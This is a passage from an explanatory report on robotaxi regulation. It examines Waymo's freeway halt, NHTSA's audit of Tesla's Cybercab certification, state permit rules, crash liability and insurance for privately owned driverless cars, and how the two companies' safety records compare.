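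Waymo paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin voluntarily, but any other choice would have been hard to defend. The cars in Phoenix presumably ran much the same software as those in San Francisco, and a crash in an Arizona work zone the week after California's finding would have been a disaster for the company. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of the 13 areas it counts, so service in the other eight did not change.

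### Whether the halt still holds

The halt appears to still be in force in early December. On 30 November, the planning news site Planetizen still described the cars as off highways in *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026), and Rivers reported the same day that Waymo had no permanent fix. Nobody seems to have reported a return to freeways since then.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One, for closed freeway lanes, covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. The other, for police officers directing traffic by hand, followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic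 Control* (2026).

The first pause lasted 71 days, from 19 May to the announcement on 29 July. A second pause of the same length, counted from 11 November, would end around 21 January 2027. That date is probably optimistic for California, because the DMV as well as Waymo now has to be satisfied with the fix, whereas Waymo could end the first pause on its own judgment.

### What the halt costs Waymo

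Waymo could take all its cars off freeways without asking any outside owners. When it filed the June recall, it told NHTSA that it did not need to notify owners or dealers because it owned all the affected cars.

Waymo also takes most of the loss from a freeway halt. Suppose a passenger pays $60 for a trip that takes 20 minutes by freeway or 45 minutes on city streets. If the car then spends 18 minutes getting to its next passenger, about the California average, it earns $95 an hour with freeways and $57 without them. Some passengers will reject the longer trip and book a human driver, who can still use the freeway. Waymo has to pay for its cars, depots and staff either way.

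Passengers also lose time on the slower trips, and Uber, whose app people in Austin use to book a Waymo, presumably loses some bookings. But a passenger who dislikes the slower trip can delete the app and owes Waymo nothing.

### The same order applied to private Cybercabs

Tesla is offering private Cybercabs only in Texas and Florida, so California's order would not apply to them today. But suppose a state with the same authority told Tesla to keep all its driverless cars off freeways, including those it had sold.

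Tesla could comply almost as fast as Waymo did. Its terms let it change the service area, so it could remove freeways from the map, and each car would plan its next trip without them. Any car already on a freeway would need to leave at the next safe exit. Owners could not ignore the order and drive on freeways themselves.

Because the cars had been sold, Tesla would have to notify their owners if it filed a recall, which Waymo did not have to do. It would also need every private car to install the new software. People often ignore recalls of ordinary cars, but Tesla could probably refuse to let a Cybercab drive until it had the update. Selling the car therefore takes away very little of Tesla's power to stop it.

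The owner would be worse off than a Waymo passenger. Someone in Austin whose commute grew from 20 minutes to 45 would lose more than four hours a week and would apparently still owe the full $299 a month, as with any other cut to the service area. If a freeway were the only permitted road between home and work, the car could not make the trip.

A wider order would cost the owner more. If a state barred Tesla's driverless cars from every road, the owner could not use the car or hire a Tesla robotaxi instead. Two Lyft rides a day for 20 working days, at the average San Francisco fare of $15.47, would cost about $619 a month. The owner would still pay for registration, insurance and parking, and the car would be hard to sell while nobody could use it.

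The owner could at least cancel the subscription and apparently restart it later, so they need not lose much more than $299 in fees during a complete stop. An owner might pay Tesla more during a long freeway ban than during a complete stop, because the car would still be useful enough during the ban to make cancelling unattractive.

| Cost | Waymo's freeway halt | Private Cybercab, freeways closed | Private Cybercab, all roads closed |
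|---|---|---|---|
| Lost fares | Waymo | None | None |
| Monthly fee | None | Owner keeps paying $299 | Owner can cancel, with no refund for the current month |
| Car that is less useful or idle | Waymo | Owner | Owner |
| Insurance and parking | Waymo | Owner | Owner |
| Slower or replacement trips | Passenger | Owner | Owner |
| Fixing the software | Waymo | Tesla | Tesla |

A small business that bought Cybercabs to earn fares, if Tesla ever allowed it, would be in the worst position. With 50 cars and fixed costs of $15,000 a year for each, it would pay about $146,000 and earn nothing during a complete stop as long as Waymo's first pause. All 50 cars would stop on the same day, so owning more would not spread the risk. Waymo has Alphabet's backing, but a business of this size might not survive.

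Tesla could fix much of this in its contract by suspending the fee while an order or a recall keeps the car off the road, and by reducing it when a large part of the service area closes. The full fee is about $10 a day per car, which is not much for Tesla to give up when its own software is at fault.

### How the loss affects the decision to stop

A company that loses fares every day its cars are off the road has a strong reason to fix them quickly, but also a reason to put off stopping them. Waymo's record this year fits both. In May it restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered roadworks. In the autumn it seems to have kept freeway rides going through eight more entries in just over five weeks, until California stepped in. Each of these may have looked less alarming because they were more spread out than the seven in May, but Waymo knew by then that it had already tried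 to fix this fault.

If Tesla had sold most of its Cybercabs, it would have less to lose by stopping them. With 10,000 privately owned cars, it would keep collecting about $3 million a month during a freeway ban. That should make it easier for Tesla to stop the cars promptly, but it would also reduce the pressure to get them back on the freeway.

This matters little at present because Tesla plans to own the vast majority of Cybercabs. An order covering all of them would also stop Tesla's own taxis, which it would want running again as soon as possible. The few private owners would benefit from this, provided Tesla did not put its own cars first.

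### Whether one operator is a weakness or a safeguard

Critics of a company-run fleet can point out how much depended on Waymo and one state agency. Passengers in Phoenix lost their freeway rides because of incidents several hundred miles away in another state. A fault in shared software can also repeat quickly across many cars. A human driver who misreads a line of cones usually makes that mistake alone, but seven Waymos entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in one day. If a city came to rely on one company for most of its taxis, a similar fault on ordinary streets could leave many people without a ride.

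That is a good argument for having several robotaxi companies with different software, but a poor one for selling Cybercabs. Even if 10,000 people in a city each owned a Cybercab, every car would still depend on Tesla's software and on Tesla's permission to drive.

The complaint about one regulator is weaker. California's order applied only within the state, and Waymo chose to go further. The DMV also acted when the company had not, so a regulator with the power to intervene was useful in this case.

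Defenders of the fleet model can say that Waymo contained the fault. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Once it decided to stop driving on freeways, it could take every car off them, and it still provides more than half a million trips a week on city streets. It also updated the software for hand signals across the fleet before it filed the recall.

But a company that can update every car quickly can spread a fix that does not work just as quickly. After the June update, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least 11 more times. NHTSA is now examining whether something similar happened with school buses. Waymo updated its software late last year to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after that update. No one was injured in the 24 freeway entries, but that may be partly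 luck, since a single entry could injure a road worker.

Waymo also points to its overall safety record, saying its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That can be true while the cars remain bad at one task, and a low average crash rate does little to reassure workers repairing a lane that the cars keep entering.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the fleet model limited the fault's effects, but only after the decision to stop. Having one operator made the withdrawal quick and complete. In the autumn, however, the decision came too late, and an outside agency had to make it for California.

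None of this is evidence that private ownership is safer. The fault was in the driving software, so a privately owned car running the same software would have gone through the same cones. In a car without controls, an owner on board would have been as helpless as the passenger in May. The halt also does not show whether Tesla's software handles freeway roadwork better or worse than Waymo's, because the incidents involved only Waymo's cars.

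During a freeway halt, whether a car has a steering wheel would matter more than who owns it. The owner of a future Toyota with both the Waymo Driver and ordinary controls could drive the freeway part of the trip themselves, but a Cybercab owner would have to take slower roads or stay at home.

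## Safety rules, permits and crash liability for a private driverless car

Federal safety standards still require some of the controls the Cybercab lacks, and Tesla is selling the car without an exemption. A buyer therefore has to consider whether the car meets federal rules, whether the state allows it on the road without a human driver, and who pays if it hits someone.

### The federal audit

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The government does not approve designs before they go on sale, but NHTSA checks vehicles afterwards. A company may not certify a car if it has reason to know that the certificate is false in an important respect.

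Most of the standards assume a human driver. The brake standard requires a foot control (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*), but the Cybercab has no pedals.

On 3 September 2026, the day Tesla opened Cybercab rides to the public in Austin, NHTSA began an audit query, which investigates the tests and reasoning behind a certification. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of cars at about 1,000. The agency is examining how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

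A week later, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. Tesla could face penalties of up to $139 million if it doesn't answer fully and truthfully, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). The agency asked about mirrors and turn signals, which normally cancel when the steering wheel turns back. It also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. Such controls might have satisfied the brake test, but removing them afterwards could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

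Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It marked its entire response confidential, so the public does not know its argument. Lambert expects Tesla to say that rules for human-operated vehicles were never meant for a car that does all the driving itself. That argument is reasonable on safety grounds, since a brake pedal is no use to someone who isn't driving, but it is weaker as a reading of the brake standard, which makes no obvious exception for such a car.

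### Certification and exemption

A company that requests an exemption accepts that its vehicle does not meet a standard and asks to put it on the road anyway. The law caps exempt vehicles at 2,500 a year but does not limit certified models. An exemption would cover 2 per cent of the 125,000 Cybercabs Tesla can build each year. The 1,107 Cybercabs on Texas's register in late November would use 44 per cent of a year's allowance.

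Amazon's Zoox self-certified its vehicle without human controls in 2022, and NHTSA challenged the certification. After about two years, Zoox said it would seek an exemption instead, which it received in summer 2026, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Zoox also agreed to stop claiming that its purpose-built vehicles met the federal standards, Gear Live (2026) reports. When Cybercab rides began in September, Tesla had not asked for an exemption, NHTSA told Axios.

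Tesla has a better chance than Zoox had, because the government now wants to change the rules. NHTSA is working on eight sets of changes, including changes to the standards for brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors. In June the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles built only to drive themselves (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, EVwire notes. But NHTSA stressed in September that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes changing them.

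New rules would help future Cybercabs more than those Tesla has already built. A car generally has to meet the standards in force when it was built, so a rule completed in 2027 would not make a 2026 certificate correct. But NHTSA would have less reason to spend years disputing the lack of a pedal it no longer required.

### What an adverse finding would mean for owners

The audit was still open on 16 November, when Potter described it, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result since.

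If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab violates a standard, Tesla would normally have to recall it. Federal law lets a manufacturer repair the vehicle, replace it with an equivalent one, or refund the price minus an allowance for depreciation. Tesla can't add a brake pedal with a software update, and a replacement Cybercab would have the same fault, so Tesla would have to make a costly refit or give a refund. It would be excused from the recall if it persuaded NHTSA that the missing part doesn't meaningfully affect safety.

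Tesla would have more freedom with the cars it keeps, because it would owe no refunds on them. It could park them until the rules change, or fit controls to some of them, though it would lose the fares in the meantime. The law would still apply to these cars, since it covers putting a non-compliant vehicle into commerce as well as selling one.

Refunding 1,000 private buyers in full would cost about $30 million, which Tesla could easily afford, but refunding 100,000 would cost $3 billion. The owners would get back most of the price but probably not their subscription fees, and they would need another car. A refund would still protect them better than Tesla's terms appear to protect an owner whose street is no longer in the service area.

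A negotiated settlement seems more likely than a mass refund. Zoox's dispute ended in an exemption, and Tesla's Lars Moravy has spoken of "a great relationship" with NHTSA's administrator. But Zoox kept its vehicles, so the agency had only one company to deal with. Once Tesla has sold Cybercabs, any settlement will also have to cover its customers' cars.

### Who needs permission from the state

The three states differ on who needs a permit and on who counts as the operator, meaning the person or system legally responsible for how the car is driven.

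| | Texas | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for private use | None | None | The manufacturer needs a DMV permit |
| Permission to sell driverless rides | State authorisation | No special driverless permit | A DMV permit and one from the Public Utilities Commission |
| Operator when nobody is driving | The driving system | The driving system | The person who engages the system |

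Texas's 2025 law requires authorisation for a private Cybercab only when it is used commercially. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* requires anyone carrying passengers or goods "in furtherance of a commercial enterprise" without a human driver to get authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). The state began enforcing this requirement on 28 May 2026. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* confirms that individually owned vehicles in personal use do not need authorisation.

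An owner could still break the law by misjudging what counts as personal use. A caterer who sends a Cybercab across Austin with a customer's lunch, for example, is probably carrying goods for a business. Doing so without authorisation is a criminal offence, and each day is a separate offence.

Other parts of the law apply to every driverless car, including private ones. The car must be able to obey traffic law and to stop safely if its driving system fails, and it needs a recording device, registration and liability insurance. Its driving system must also comply with federal law, including the safety standards. An adverse finding by NHTSA could therefore make a private Cybercab illegal to use in Texas. Tesla might argue that this requirement covers only the driving system, which does not include a brake pedal. The wording gives that argument some support, but it has not been tested in court,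 so an owner who relied on it would be taking a legal risk.

In Texas, nobody on board needs a licence while the system is driving. Police ticket the authorisation holder if the car is working commercially and the owner if it is not, according to TxDMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025). In October NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, including Cybercabs, speed through active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and the agency had yet to decide whether to grant the petition, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). If this happened in Texas, Tesla would get the ticket for one of its own taxis, but the owner of a Cybercab in private use would get the ticket despite having no way to slow the car down.

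The state also has less power over private cars. TxDMV can suspend or restrict a company's authorisation when a car has caused or is likely to cause serious injury, though it must first give notice and time to fix the problem. An owner using a Cybercab privately has no authorisation to suspend. Only commercial operators have to file a plan for how emergency crews should handle and tow the car, although Tesla's plan for its taxis should be useful for a private Cybercab too.

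Texas law could also allow the lending scheme Musk has promised, because a ride-hailing company with a state permit may use driverless cars "operated under a contract" as well as its own. Tesla's terms of sale are therefore a bigger obstacle than the statute to owners earning fares in Texas.

Florida treats private owners similarly. Its statute lets a fully autonomous car drive with nobody on board and treats the driving system as the operator. Companies selling driverless rides must carry $1 million of insurance, but they don't need a separate permit for driverless operation.

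California requires the manufacturer to get the permit, even for cars it sells. Mercedes-Benz, for example, obtained a DMV permit for a system that drives its customers' cars in limited conditions. Tesla has had permission to test in California with a safety driver, but it does not appear to hold any driverless permit there, so a Californian could not legally use a Cybercab on public roads.

If Tesla did get a permit, California could use it to restrict private Cybercabs, much as the state restricted Waymo's taxis on freeways. The owner might also have more responsibility than in Texas. Under California's vehicle code, when nobody is in the driver's seat, the operator is whoever causes the technology to engage. That could be an owner who taps a destination on the screen.

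### One crash under each arrangement

Suppose a driverless car in Austin turns left across a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's leg. Nobody on board caused the crash, and the cyclist's medical bills and lost wages come to $150,000.

If the car belongs to Waymo's fleet, the cyclist will probably sue Waymo for both negligence and a defective product, because Waymo runs the service and supplies the driving system. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, for instance by sending out a car with a sensor that Waymo knew was faulty. In Texas, someone who claims that a product's design was defective generally has to show that a safer alternative existed.

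Waymo or its insurer would pay first. Texas applies its insurance rules for ride-hailing drivers to driverless cars, and these require $1 million of cover during a passenger's trip. The cyclist might also sue the carmaker or Uber, which takes the bookings in Austin, but would not have to work out how the companies share the cost before making a claim.

If the car is a private Cybercab, the cyclist will probably file a claim with the owner's insurer first. Texas requires only $30,000 of liability coverage per injured person for an ordinary car, a fifth of this bill. The insurer might not pay even that, because liability insurance covers what the policyholder legally owes, and an owner who was reading in the passenger seat may owe nothing. The cyclist would have a stronger negligence claim if the owner had ignored a warning about a dirty camera or skipped required maintenance.

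Otherwise the cyclist's main claim is against Tesla for a defective product. Tesla has far more money than the owner, but the cyclist would need recordings that Tesla may control and experts to explain what the software did. The owner's insurer might settle with the cyclist and then try to recover the money from Tesla. Muller reports that it is unclear how Tesla and the owner would divide liability.

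| Who suffers a loss | Car in Waymo's fleet | Private Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| The cyclist | Claims against Waymo for negligence or a defect; Waymo or its insurer pays first | Claims against the owner for negligence and Tesla for a defect; the owner's insurer usually gets the first claim |
| Someone in the car | A paying passenger claims against Waymo | An injured owner uses their own medical cover, then may sue Tesla |
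| Whoever owns the damaged car | Waymo or its insurer pays | The owner's collision insurance pays, if they bought it, and the insurer may then pursue Tesla |

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its older driver-assistance software, and the driver two-thirds responsible. Tesla's share, including punitive damages, came to about $243 million, and the company said it would appeal. In a Cybercab crash there would be no driver to take most of the blame, which could greatly affect liability.

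Tesla could make crash liability much simpler by promising to pay for crashes its software causes. Volvo's chief executive made such a promise for self-driving Volvos in 2015. Published accounts of Tesla's sales terms include no similar promise, only a requirement that owners buy their own insurance.

### What insurers are offering

Standard car policies usually do not cover the risks of self-driving cars, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). A Cybercab buyer should therefore get an insurer's written agreement before relying on a family policy to cover the car.

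At least one insurer, Roamly, has announced a policy for the Cybercab. On 18 November, five days after Tesla's offer, it said it would cover the car wherever Tesla sells it (Scott, 2026, *Roamly Targets Tesla*). Roamly will collect driving data through Tesla's connection to the car, and existing customers can add a Cybercab to their policy without a separate application. Scott gives no price or liability limit, and does not say whether Roamly would pay an injured cyclist before anyone had determined whether Tesla was to blame.

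Roamly charges 31 cents per autonomous mile for its earlier product, which covers Teslas using FSD. At that rate, a Cybercab owner would pay $3,720 a year for 12,000 miles, or $1,860 for 6,000. The actual rate could be quite different, since the earlier product covers cars with a human driver. Roamly also has a commercial connection with Tesla. It calls itself a "Master Fleet Partner" and takes expressions of interest in Cybercab orders.

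Another insurer, Lemonade, sells a policy for Teslas using FSD. In October, Lemonade (2026) extended it to cars with the older Hardware 3 computer. Neither Lemonade nor Tesla's own insurance business appears to have announced cover for the Cybercab. If Tesla insured the car as well as supplying the software, the cyclist might be spared a long argument between two companies about who should pay.

### Waymo's crash record

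Waymo's reported reductions of 82 per cent in injury-causing crashes and 95 per cent in serious ones come from this calculation:

Reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile ÷ human drivers' crashes per mile)

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven in the areas where it operates. Kusano and colleagues explain that the police records need adjusting because people do not report every crash, so the raw human figures are too low. Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive, because busy city streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

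Earlier editions of the analysis estimated the human rate at about four injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had nearly 1,100 injury crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, and an 82 per cent reduction would leave about 195. With that many crashes, the overall result is hard to attribute to chance. The size of the reduction is less certain because it depends on adjustments that Waymo's own researchers made to the human figures.

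The result also depends on the kind of crash. In its first national television commercial, Waymo claimed that its driver was ten times safer than a human, according to Ride AI's *AVs Are A National Issue Now*. An 82 per cent reduction makes the rate between five and six times lower, while a 95 per cent reduction makes it 20 times lower.

Insurers may find data on claims more useful than data on crashes. In 2024 Di Lillo and colleagues, a team from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with claims for human-driven cars. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims and 88 per cent fewer property damage claims. The study covers less than a tenth of Waymo's current mileage, but comparing claims for both groups avoids some of the problem of unreported crashes.

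### Tesla's crash record

There is much less public data on Tesla's robotaxis. By early 2026, Electrek had counted 14 crashes in Tesla's reports to NHTSA over an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles, all in cars with safety monitors. The crash and mileage totals will have grown since. The count includes minor bumps that a human driver might never report, so comparing it with police figures would make Tesla look worse than it is.

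In July 2026 Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" over 380,000 miles without a monitor, which is weak evidence of safety. At four injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average about 1.5 over that distance, and they would have none about one time in five by chance.

The 10 million autonomous miles that Tesla announced in December would be a much better test. Human drivers would have about 40 injury crashes over that distance, and a fleet with Waymo's crash rate would have about seven. But the total may include miles with a monitor on board, who could have prevented crashes that the software would have caused.

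Tesla has also reported some of its safety data late and sought to keep some confidential. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) describes numerous crash reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. In July 2025 the agency asked for details of the Austin service, including fleet size, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). Tesla asked the agency to keep its whole answer confidential, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) confirms that no public version exists.

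Texas cannot easily fill the gap. When the City of Dallas asked the state to require crash histories from companies seeking authorisation, TxDMV replied that the law did not allow it.

Tesla also advertises FSD as roughly seven times safer than human drivers, over more than 15 billion miles. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the statistics behind such claims misleading and incomplete. Even complete and accurate figures for FSD would be a poor guide to the Cybercab's safety, because the Cybercab has no driver to step in.

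### Why the two records are not comparable

Comparing the two companies' crashes per mile would not show which one drives more safely. Waymo's count covers only miles without a human driver, while much of Tesla's early record comes from cars with human monitors. The companies also drive in different mixes of cities. Tesla's software has changed a great deal since its first few hundred thousand miles, so its early crash rate may overstate how often the current version crashes.

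A fair comparison would count the same kind of crash in the same city over the same months, and only for cars with nobody supervising. Austin is the obvious place, since both companies drive there. Tesla would need to publish its driverless miles separately and describe each crash in enough detail for outsiders to classify it.

An insurer pricing a private Cybercab would still have to guess at some of the risk. Both records come from taxis that paid staff clean and check, and nobody yet has crash figures for privately owned driverless cars.
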